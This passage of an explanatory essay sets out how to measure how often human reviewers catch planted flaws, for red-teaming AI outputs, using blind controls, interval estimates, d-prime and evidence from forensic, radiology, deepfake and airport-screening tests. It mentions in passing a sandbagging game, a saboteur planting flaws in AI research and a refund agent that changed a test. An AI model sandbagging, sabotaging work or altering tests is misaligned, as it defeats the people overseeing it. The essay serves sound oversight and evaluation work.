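### Making a model as fallible as a person

One response is to make the model act less capable than it is. *"Act Like a 5th Grader" is Not Enough* (Balog and Bakken, 2026) compared models with 2,359 Norwegian pupils in grades 4 to 6 who had taken reading tests. In the half of the sample used for comparison, pupils averaged 69 percent. Six models told to answer like a typical 10- or 11-year-old averaged between 96 and 98 percent, even though the prompt reminded them that such a pupil might make mistakes. Using their scores to predict the pupils' results would have given estimates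 27 to 30 points too high.

The researchers then had each model write down up to four facts from the text, took the text away, and made it answer from those notes. This reduced the gap to between 3 and 13 points. But the models and the pupils still struggled with different questions. Their success rates on individual questions had a correlation of between 0.22 and 0.38, compared with 0.90 between two groups of real pupils. Random guessing reached 0.41, probably because both guessers and pupils do worst on questions where they have to tick several boxes.

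With two facts chosen to suit each question, the correlation rose to as much as 0.46, but the scores were again at least 22 points too high. A handicapped model could therefore match the average human detection rate and still predict poorly which flaws people miss.

*Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation* (2026) reports that models without later training as assistants make many typical human mistakes, though usually less often than people. It proposes a second model that would decide whether a person with a given background could be expected to know a fact or use a method. This might help, but if the second model overestimates what a less informed person knows, it would reproduce the curse of knowledge.

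AI models that stand in for people seem to need data from those people. In *LLMs struggle to simulate human belief updates in controlled environments*, Pohl, Mehta and colleagues (2026) used six models to simulate how 391 people in the UK changed their opinions after reading Reddit comments. When given each person's actual starting opinion, five of the models showed no systematic bias, though the errors for individuals varied. The researchers consider such simulations unreliable without realistic starting opinions.

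For code review, the equivalent would be results from human reviewers on similar flaws. The red-teamer could use these to check whether the model misses the same flaws as people do. It may miss different ones, since the programmers in *FindTheFlaws* caught nearly all of the bugs that GPT-4 had missed.

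## How to measure detectability without relying on informed judgment

The red-teamer needs reviews from people who don't know where the holiday bug is, whether to find out how many people would miss it or to check a model used in place of human reviewers. An ordinary experiment can provide these reviews, and hospitals, crime laboratories and airports have tried most of its components.

### Setting up the test

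Suppose she has 100 programs, each with one planted flaw. A fair test could work like this:

1. Define a catch. Reviewers accept or flag each program and write down what is wrong with any they flag. The team decides beforehand whether every flag on a flawed program counts as a catch, or only one that names the planted flaw, and records both.
2. Mix in clean controls. Each flawed program has a twin without the flaw, and no reviewer sees both. Someone makes harmless edits to the clean twins too, so that signs of editing don't give the flawed ones away.
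3. Separate the roles. The people who plant the flaws don't review, score or talk to the reviewers. A third party scores the results, much as the sandbagging game had a referee.
4. Copy the real job. Reviewers get their usual time, tools, instructions and rejection form, and flaws turn up about as often as they would at work.
5. Collect predictions before the results come in. One group of predictors learns what each flaw is and where. Another sees the same programs and learns only that each contains a flaw. Both predict what percentage of reviewers will catch it, using the definition from step 1, and what percentage will flag a clean program.
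6. Ask the reviewers afterwards what they thought the test was for, how many programs they believed were flawed, and whether any looked planted.

The result can depend on what counts as a catch. The Houston Forensic Science Center, a public crime laboratory, mixes mock cases into its examiners' normal work. *Blind testing in firearms* (Neuman, Hundl and colleagues, 2022) reports on 51 of these cases, in which examiners judged whether bullets or cartridge cases came from the same gun. The examiners never matched items from different guns or ruled out a true match, but they answered "inconclusive" in 225 of the 529 comparisons that had a definite right answer. Their accuracy is 100 percent if "inconclusive" doesn't count as an error, and 57 percent if only the right answer counts as a success. The laboratory accepted the inconclusive answers, which is reasonable for bullets with few usable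 marks. However, the managers who judged the results had also assessed the evidence beforehand, which step 3 is meant to prevent. It is similarly unclear whether a code reviewer has caught a flaw if they write "might be worth checking the validation" and then approve the program, so the team should decide how to count such comments before it sees any reviews.

Scorers can suffer from the curse of knowledge too. If they know that a program is missing a check, a vague comment like "the input handling looks thin" may read to them as a clear reference to it. One safeguard is to also give them comments on an otherwise identical program that has the check, without revealing which version each comment is about. If they credit a comment on the clean version with finding the missing check, they are being too generous. They should also look at whether an apparent false alarm points to a real flaw that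 nobody planted.

The second group of predictors lets researchers estimate how much of the overestimate comes from knowing the flaw, since people who don't know it may also guess too high, as they did in the picture experiment. These predictors should also report whether they found the flaw, because anyone who finds it is no longer uninformed.

### A worked example

Suppose 100 reviewers each judge one flawed program and one clean one, and no two reviewers see the same program. Any flag on a flawed program counts as a catch. On average, informed predictors expect reviewers to catch 60 percent of the flaws, and uninformed predictors expect 45 percent.

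| | Flawed programs | Clean programs |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 38 | 12 |
| Accepted | 62 | 88 |

The overestimate is 60 − 38 = 22 percentage points. The uninformed predictors overestimated by 7 points, so knowing the flaws accounts for about 15 of the 22.

Another 100 reviewers would probably not catch exactly 38. The Wilson interval, a standard way to express this uncertainty for a percentage, is

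(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

where p is the observed rate, n is the number of judgments, and z is 1.96 for a 95 percent interval. With p = 0.38 and n = 100, it runs from about 29 to 48 percent. The informed prediction of 60 percent is well outside it. The overestimate could be anywhere from about 12 to 31 points, even before allowing for disagreement among the predictors.

The detection rate alone doesn't show how well reviewers tell flawed programs from clean ones. Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to separate skill from willingness to say yes, offers a measure called d′ ("d-prime"). It converts each rate to a position on a standard bell curve and subtracts one from the other:

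d′ = z(detection rate) − z(false alarm rate) = −0.305 − (−1.175) = 0.87

Here z(0.38) is the point on the standard normal curve with 38 percent of the area to its left. A d′ of 0 means reviewers can't tell the two kinds of program apart. At 0.87, a reviewer shown one of each side by side would pick out the flawed one about 73 percent of the time. These figures assume that reviewers' impressions of flawed and clean programs follow bell curves of equal width, which is only roughly true in practice.

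Now suppose the same reviewers became more suspicious, without getting better at telling flawed programs from clean ones, and flagged 30 percent of the clean programs. With d′ still at 0.87, they would also flag about 63 percent of the flawed ones. The informed prediction of 60 percent would then look very accurate, and only the clean controls would show that the higher detection rate came with more false alarms.

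Some of the 38 catches may also be luck. Reviewers flagged 12 percent of programs that had no planted flaw, so they probably flagged some of the flawed programs for reasons unrelated to the flaw. Suppose only 27 of the 38 flags named the planted flaw. If the predictors had been asked how many reviewers would name it and had still answered 60 percent, they would have overestimated by 33 points.

False alarms matter even more when flaws are rare. If 1 percent of real programs are flawed, 10,000 programs include 100 flawed ones and 9,900 clean ones. Reviewers would flag 38 of the flawed programs and 1,188 of the clean ones, so only 38 of their 1,226 flags, or about 3 percent, would be correct. In the test, where half the programs were flawed, 76 percent of flags were correct. A manager who saw only the test results might expect most flags to be worth investigating, and people who investigate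 mostly false alarms may stop doing it carefully.

### Why repeated judgments count for less

The interval of 29 to 48 percent is valid only if the 100 judgments are independent. Most teams would find it easier to hire ten reviewers and give each of them ten flawed programs. But if one of those reviewers is careless, all ten of her judgments suffer, so they provide less information than ten judgments from ten people. A common approximation is

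effective number of judgments = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

where m is the number of judgments per reviewer and ρ measures how alike one reviewer's judgments are, from 0 (no more alike than anyone else's) to 1 (identical). With m = 10 and a modest ρ of 0.1, the 100 judgments are worth about 53, and the interval widens to between 26 and 52 percent.

Reusing the same program has a similar and probably larger effect, because some flaws are far easier to see than others, as in the vacation code. If the team shows five programs to 20 reviewers each and ρ is 0.2, the 100 judgments carry about as much information as 21 independent ones, and the interval runs from 21 to 59 percent, which almost includes the informed prediction. With 100 reviews of a single program, the team could measure how visible its flaw is but would learn little about other flaws. The same is true of running one AI reviewer on it 100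 times.

The Houston firearms tests show how much it can matter whether conclusions are independent. The 570 conclusions came from only 51 cases and 11 examiners, and the same bullet could appear in several comparisons. If all 570 were independent, a record with no errors would rule out a true error rate above about 0.5 percent. If the conclusions within each case were either all right or all wrong, it would rule out only rates above about 6 percent. The actual limit is probably somewhere in between. Teams can use statistical methods that allow for grouped data, but it's better to use more reviewers and more flaws.

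### Reviewers who know that something may be wrong

Blinding hides which outputs are flawed, but reviewers may still know they are being tested and look harder than usual. Forensic laboratories have long had this problem. *Implementation of a Blind Quality Control Program in a Forensic Laboratory* (Hundl, Neuman and colleagues, 2019) cites a 1977 study in which laboratories received both declared tests and samples disguised as routine work. The laboratories missed more and raised more false alarms on the disguised samples, so the declared tests made them look more accurate than they were on routine work.

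Experiments with deepfakes, videos that AI has altered to show something false, suggest how often people notice deception when they have no warning. In *Deepfake detection with and without content warnings*, Lewis, Vu and colleagues (2023) randomly assigned about 1,100 people in the UK to three groups, all of which watched five short videos of the actor Tom Cruise. The first group saw only real videos. The second saw four real videos and one convincing deepfake, without a warning. Asked afterwards whether they had noticed anything out of the ordinary, 34.1 percent of the first group and 32.9 percent of the second said yes. The deepfake made no measurable difference, but without the first group for comparison, one might have concluded that a third of viewers noticed it.

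The third group knew that at least one video was a deepfake. Only 21.6 percent picked the deepfake and nothing else, while 45 percent picked more than one video and so flagged at least one real one, though some of them may also have picked the deepfake. The warning didn't enable most people to single out the fake. But we can't measure the warning's effect by subtracting one group's result from another's, because the warned group answered a different question. And since everyone saw the same deepfake, even a very large sample would reveal little about other deepfakes.

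Two more studies measured both detection and false alarms. Lovato, St-Onge and colleagues (2022), in *Diverse Misinformation*, told 2,016 people that they were judging communication styles, and revealed only after the videos that some might be fake. Chen and Goh (2026), in *Seeing, Hearing, and Knowing Together*, asked 195 young adults from the start to judge whether each video was real. The first row below is approximate because it is calculated from rounded totals.

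| | Fakes called fake | Real videos called fake | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lovato and colleagues, no warning | 28% | 27% | about 0 |
| Chen and Goh, looking for fakes | 72% | 21% | 1.4 |

The gap is enormous, but the warning can't explain all of it. Chen and Goh used clips, mostly up to a minute long, of public figures whose voices and opinions viewers might know. Lovato and colleagues used ten-second clips. They compare their overall accuracy of 51 percent with 66 percent in an earlier study by Groh and colleagues, which used the same collection of videos and told people to look for fakes. That is a closer comparison, though the people in the earlier study had chosen to visit a website about spotting deepfakes.

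Detection also depends on the type of fault that people expect. *Visual Illusions in Radiology* (Alexander, Yazdanie and colleagues, 2021) describes an experiment in which 20 of 24 radiologists searching scans for lung nodules failed to notice a picture of a gorilla 48 times the size of a nodule. A test whose instructions mention security may therefore overestimate how often reviewers who are not thinking about security would notice a security flaw, and underestimate how often they would notice other kinds of flaw. Braz and colleagues found the first effect when they told developers what the study was about.

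### Faults that are rare

People also miss more faults when faults are rare. In *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to the normal work of 14 radiologists over nine months. This raised the share of cases with cancer from about 0.3 to about 1 percent, too little for the radiologists to notice. Six of them later read all 100 added cases in one laboratory session, where half had cancer.

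The radiologists missed 30 percent of the cancers in the clinic and 12 percent of the same cancers in the laboratory. All six laboratory readers found 7 of the 15 cancers missed in the clinic, so those 7 weren't especially hard to see. The false alarm rate was somewhat lower in the clinic, 20 percent versus 27 percent, but that difference could be due to chance.

One explanation is that people become more reluctant to flag anything when they rarely find a real fault. That probably accounts for only part of the higher miss rate in the clinic. The rates give a d′ of 1.79 in the laboratory and 1.37 in the clinic. If only the radiologists' reluctance had changed, a fall in false alarms from 27 to 20 percent would have come with a miss rate of about 17 percent, not 30. They may also have searched less thoroughly in the clinic, but these calculations are rough because there were only 50 cancers.

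The two settings differed in more than the number of cancers, since the radiologists knew that the laboratory session was a study. Evans and colleagues argue that, if anything, the radiologists should have been more careful in the clinic, where the patients were real. An experiment by Wolfe and colleagues provides stronger support because it changed only how often the target appeared. *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers* reports that people missed 7 percent of targets when targets appeared half the time, 16 percent when they appeared 10 percent of the time, and 30 percent when they appeared 1 percent of the time.

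In the worked example, half the programs were flawed. If the rarity of flaws in real work affected code reviewers as much as the change of setting affected these radiologists, on the bell-curve scale used for d′, the reviewers would detect about 17 percent of flaws instead of 38. The informed predictors' estimate would then be 43 points too high instead of 22. Nobody has shown that the effect is equally large for code, but a test with many flaws will probably overstate how well reviewers detect them in real work.

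The remedy is to slip the flawed outputs into ordinary work, as Evans and colleagues did. Reviewers can agree to this in advance, as the radiologists did, without knowing when the test cases will arrive. The test cases have to be well disguised. Houston's staff invent suspects, use police packaging, and register volunteers' fingerprints in a local database under false names, yet analysts still recognised 51 of the 973 mock cases submitted between 2015 and 2018. If reviewers recognise some of the planted programs, the team should report the detection rate both with and without those programs, because the reviewers who recognise them may also be the ones who catch the most flaws.

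### Fake threats in airport luggage

Airports have used planted faults on a much larger scale. In threat image projection, the X-ray machine adds a stored picture of a gun, knife or bomb to the image of a passenger's bag. If the screener presses a button to report a threat, the system immediately reveals whether it was a fake. If it was not, staff inspect the bag. The fakes show how well screeners perform, and also make threats appear more often, which should help screeners stay alert.

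Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, in *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, analysed 1.2 million of these fakes, shown to 728 screeners at a European airport over four years. They compared the results with 1,184 covert tests, in which people tried to carry real prohibited items through the checkpoint. Screeners who caught more fakes also tended to catch more real items. On average, though, screeners caught 79 percent of the real items, a smaller share than they caught of the fakes. So the fakes were useful for comparing screeners but overstated how many real threats the screeners would catch.

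This may be partly because many fakes look fake. In *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (2022), 51 screeners rated 600 such images and judged that about a third contained visual errors or unrealistic scenarios. For example, an object might pass through the heel of a shoe, or a gun might lie on top of a small purse, where a terrorist would be unlikely to put it. The screeners found these problems in 65 percent of images that showed the threat among loose items in a tray, but in only 8 percent of those that showed it in a bag.

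A planted bug can stand out if the code around it looks polished, or if the style of the person who wrote it differs from the AI model's. Reviewers may then learn to spot signs of tampering instead of bugs. Asking a few people who won't take part in the test to guess which programs were altered would reveal this problem before it distorts the results.

Buser and colleagues warn that immediate feedback can also mislead screeners, who may assume a bag is safe when the system reports that they haven't found a fake. A code reviewer could make the same mistake if a message confirmed each planted bug she found, since she would be inclined to dismiss her other suspicions when no message appeared.

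The airport data also show how many tests it takes to judge an individual. In the first five half-year periods, when the fakes were hard enough to be informative, it took roughly 100 fakes per screener to reach a reliability of 0.7, meaning that 70 percent of the variation in scores reflected real differences between screeners and the rest was noise. Buser and colleagues recommend a reliability of at least 0.8 if the results have consequences for the person, and reaching that took between 159 and 324 fakes. A company that gives each reviewer ten flawed programs can estimate how well the group performs, but ten are too few to decide whom to retrain.

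The airport couldn't measure false alarms. The system counted how often screeners rejected bags that had no fake in them, but many of those bags broke other rules, such as the limit on liquids. The hit rate therefore can't show whether a screener is good at spotting fakes or just rejects a lot of bags.

### Recording a judgment before learning the answer

Sometimes a blind panel is not available, for example when one investigator has to work out what went wrong in a single transcript. *Sequential Unmasking* (Krane, Ford and colleagues, 2008) proposed a method for a similar situation in forensic science, where DNA samples are hard to interpret because they are damaged or contain DNA from several people. An analyst who already knows the suspect's profile may see it in such a sample.

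Under their procedure, the analyst first interprets the crime-scene sample alone and records which genetic markers would include or exclude someone. Next, the analyst sees the profile of anyone whose DNA should be there, such as the victim, and calculates how common the remaining markers are in the population. Only then does the analyst see the suspect's profile. A separate case manager, who knows the facts of the case, decides what to test and controls what the analyst learns.

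Analysts could later change their first interpretation, as long as they documented the change. In *Context Management Toolbox*, Dror, Thompson and colleagues (2015) considered this too lenient, because documenting a biased change doesn't make it less biased. They suggested that analysts also record their confidence at the first stage. Revising a tentative judgment would then be easy to justify, while revising a confident one might require a blind review by someone else.

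An investigator could treat the refund agent's transcript in the same way. She would first read it without knowing what happened, mark any suspicious lines and note how sure she is. A colleague would then tell her that the company overpaid refunds, and later point out the line where the agent changed the test. If she hadn't marked that line, her notes would make it hard to claim afterwards that anyone would have seen it. But if she investigates only disasters, she will know from the start that something went wrong, so the colleague would also have to give her some harmless transcripts.

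The case for sequential unmasking rests more on general evidence of bias than on trials of the method. In a reply to the original proposal, the biologist Jeffrey Wells agreed with its aim but pointed out that nobody knew how often such bias affected DNA analysis, so laboratories that adopted the procedure wouldn't know whether it had helped. Another critic, Brent Ostrum, found that several of the studies cited in its defence had tested students, not qualified examiners. According to a U.S. Department of Justice article about a pilot in Costa Rica, very few laboratories have successfully introduced significant measures against bias. The logic is still sound, because information can't influence a judgment that someone recorded before receiving it.

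### Cost, and what informed estimates are good for

At half an hour per review, the 200 reviews in the worked example would take 100 hours, plus the time to plant the flaws and collect predictions. A separate test in which only 1 percent of programs were flawed would need 10,000 reviews, or 5,000 hours, to include 100 flawed programs. Adding the 100 flawed programs to reviewers' ordinary work would take only about 50 extra hours, because they are checking the other programs anyway. However, the results would take longer to arrive, and the team would have to estimate false alarms from programs it hadn't confirmed to be clean. It would also need a reliable way to stop planted bugs from reaching customers. As safeguards, Evans and colleagues used fictitious patient details and told any radiologist who tried to file an abnormal report on a planted case that it was a test.

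A small pilot takes less work but may give only a rough estimate of the detection rate. If reviewers catch 10 of 25 flaws, the Wilson interval runs from 23 to 59 percent. This would rule out a claim that reviewers catch 90 percent of such flaws, but would barely rule out a claim of 60 percent.

Informed estimates can reduce the amount of testing needed, because people who know the flaws are often better at ranking them than at predicting detection rates. The airport's quality control team rated how difficult each covert test was. After allowing for the type of item and other factors, the odds that a screener found an item were about eight times higher in the tests rated easiest than in those rated hardest. The team reviewed its ratings after learning the results, so hindsight may have made the ratings look more accurate than they were. But the saboteur's ratings of flaws in AI research also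 had some value.

Suppose the red-teamer has 300 flaws and rates 60 of them as easy to catch, 120 as medium and 120 as hard. The team picks 30 at random from each group and tests them blind, and reviewers catch 70 percent of the easy flaws, 40 percent of the medium and 10 percent of the hard. The estimated overall rate is (60 × 0.70 + 120 × 0.40 + 120 × 0.10) / 300, or 34 percent. The red-teamer didn't have to predict any of these rates. If she had put some hard flaws in the medium group, that group's measured rate would have been lower, and the overall estimate would still be sound. The team would need to measure the rates again if someone else rated the flaws, or if the reviewers or the kind of program changed.
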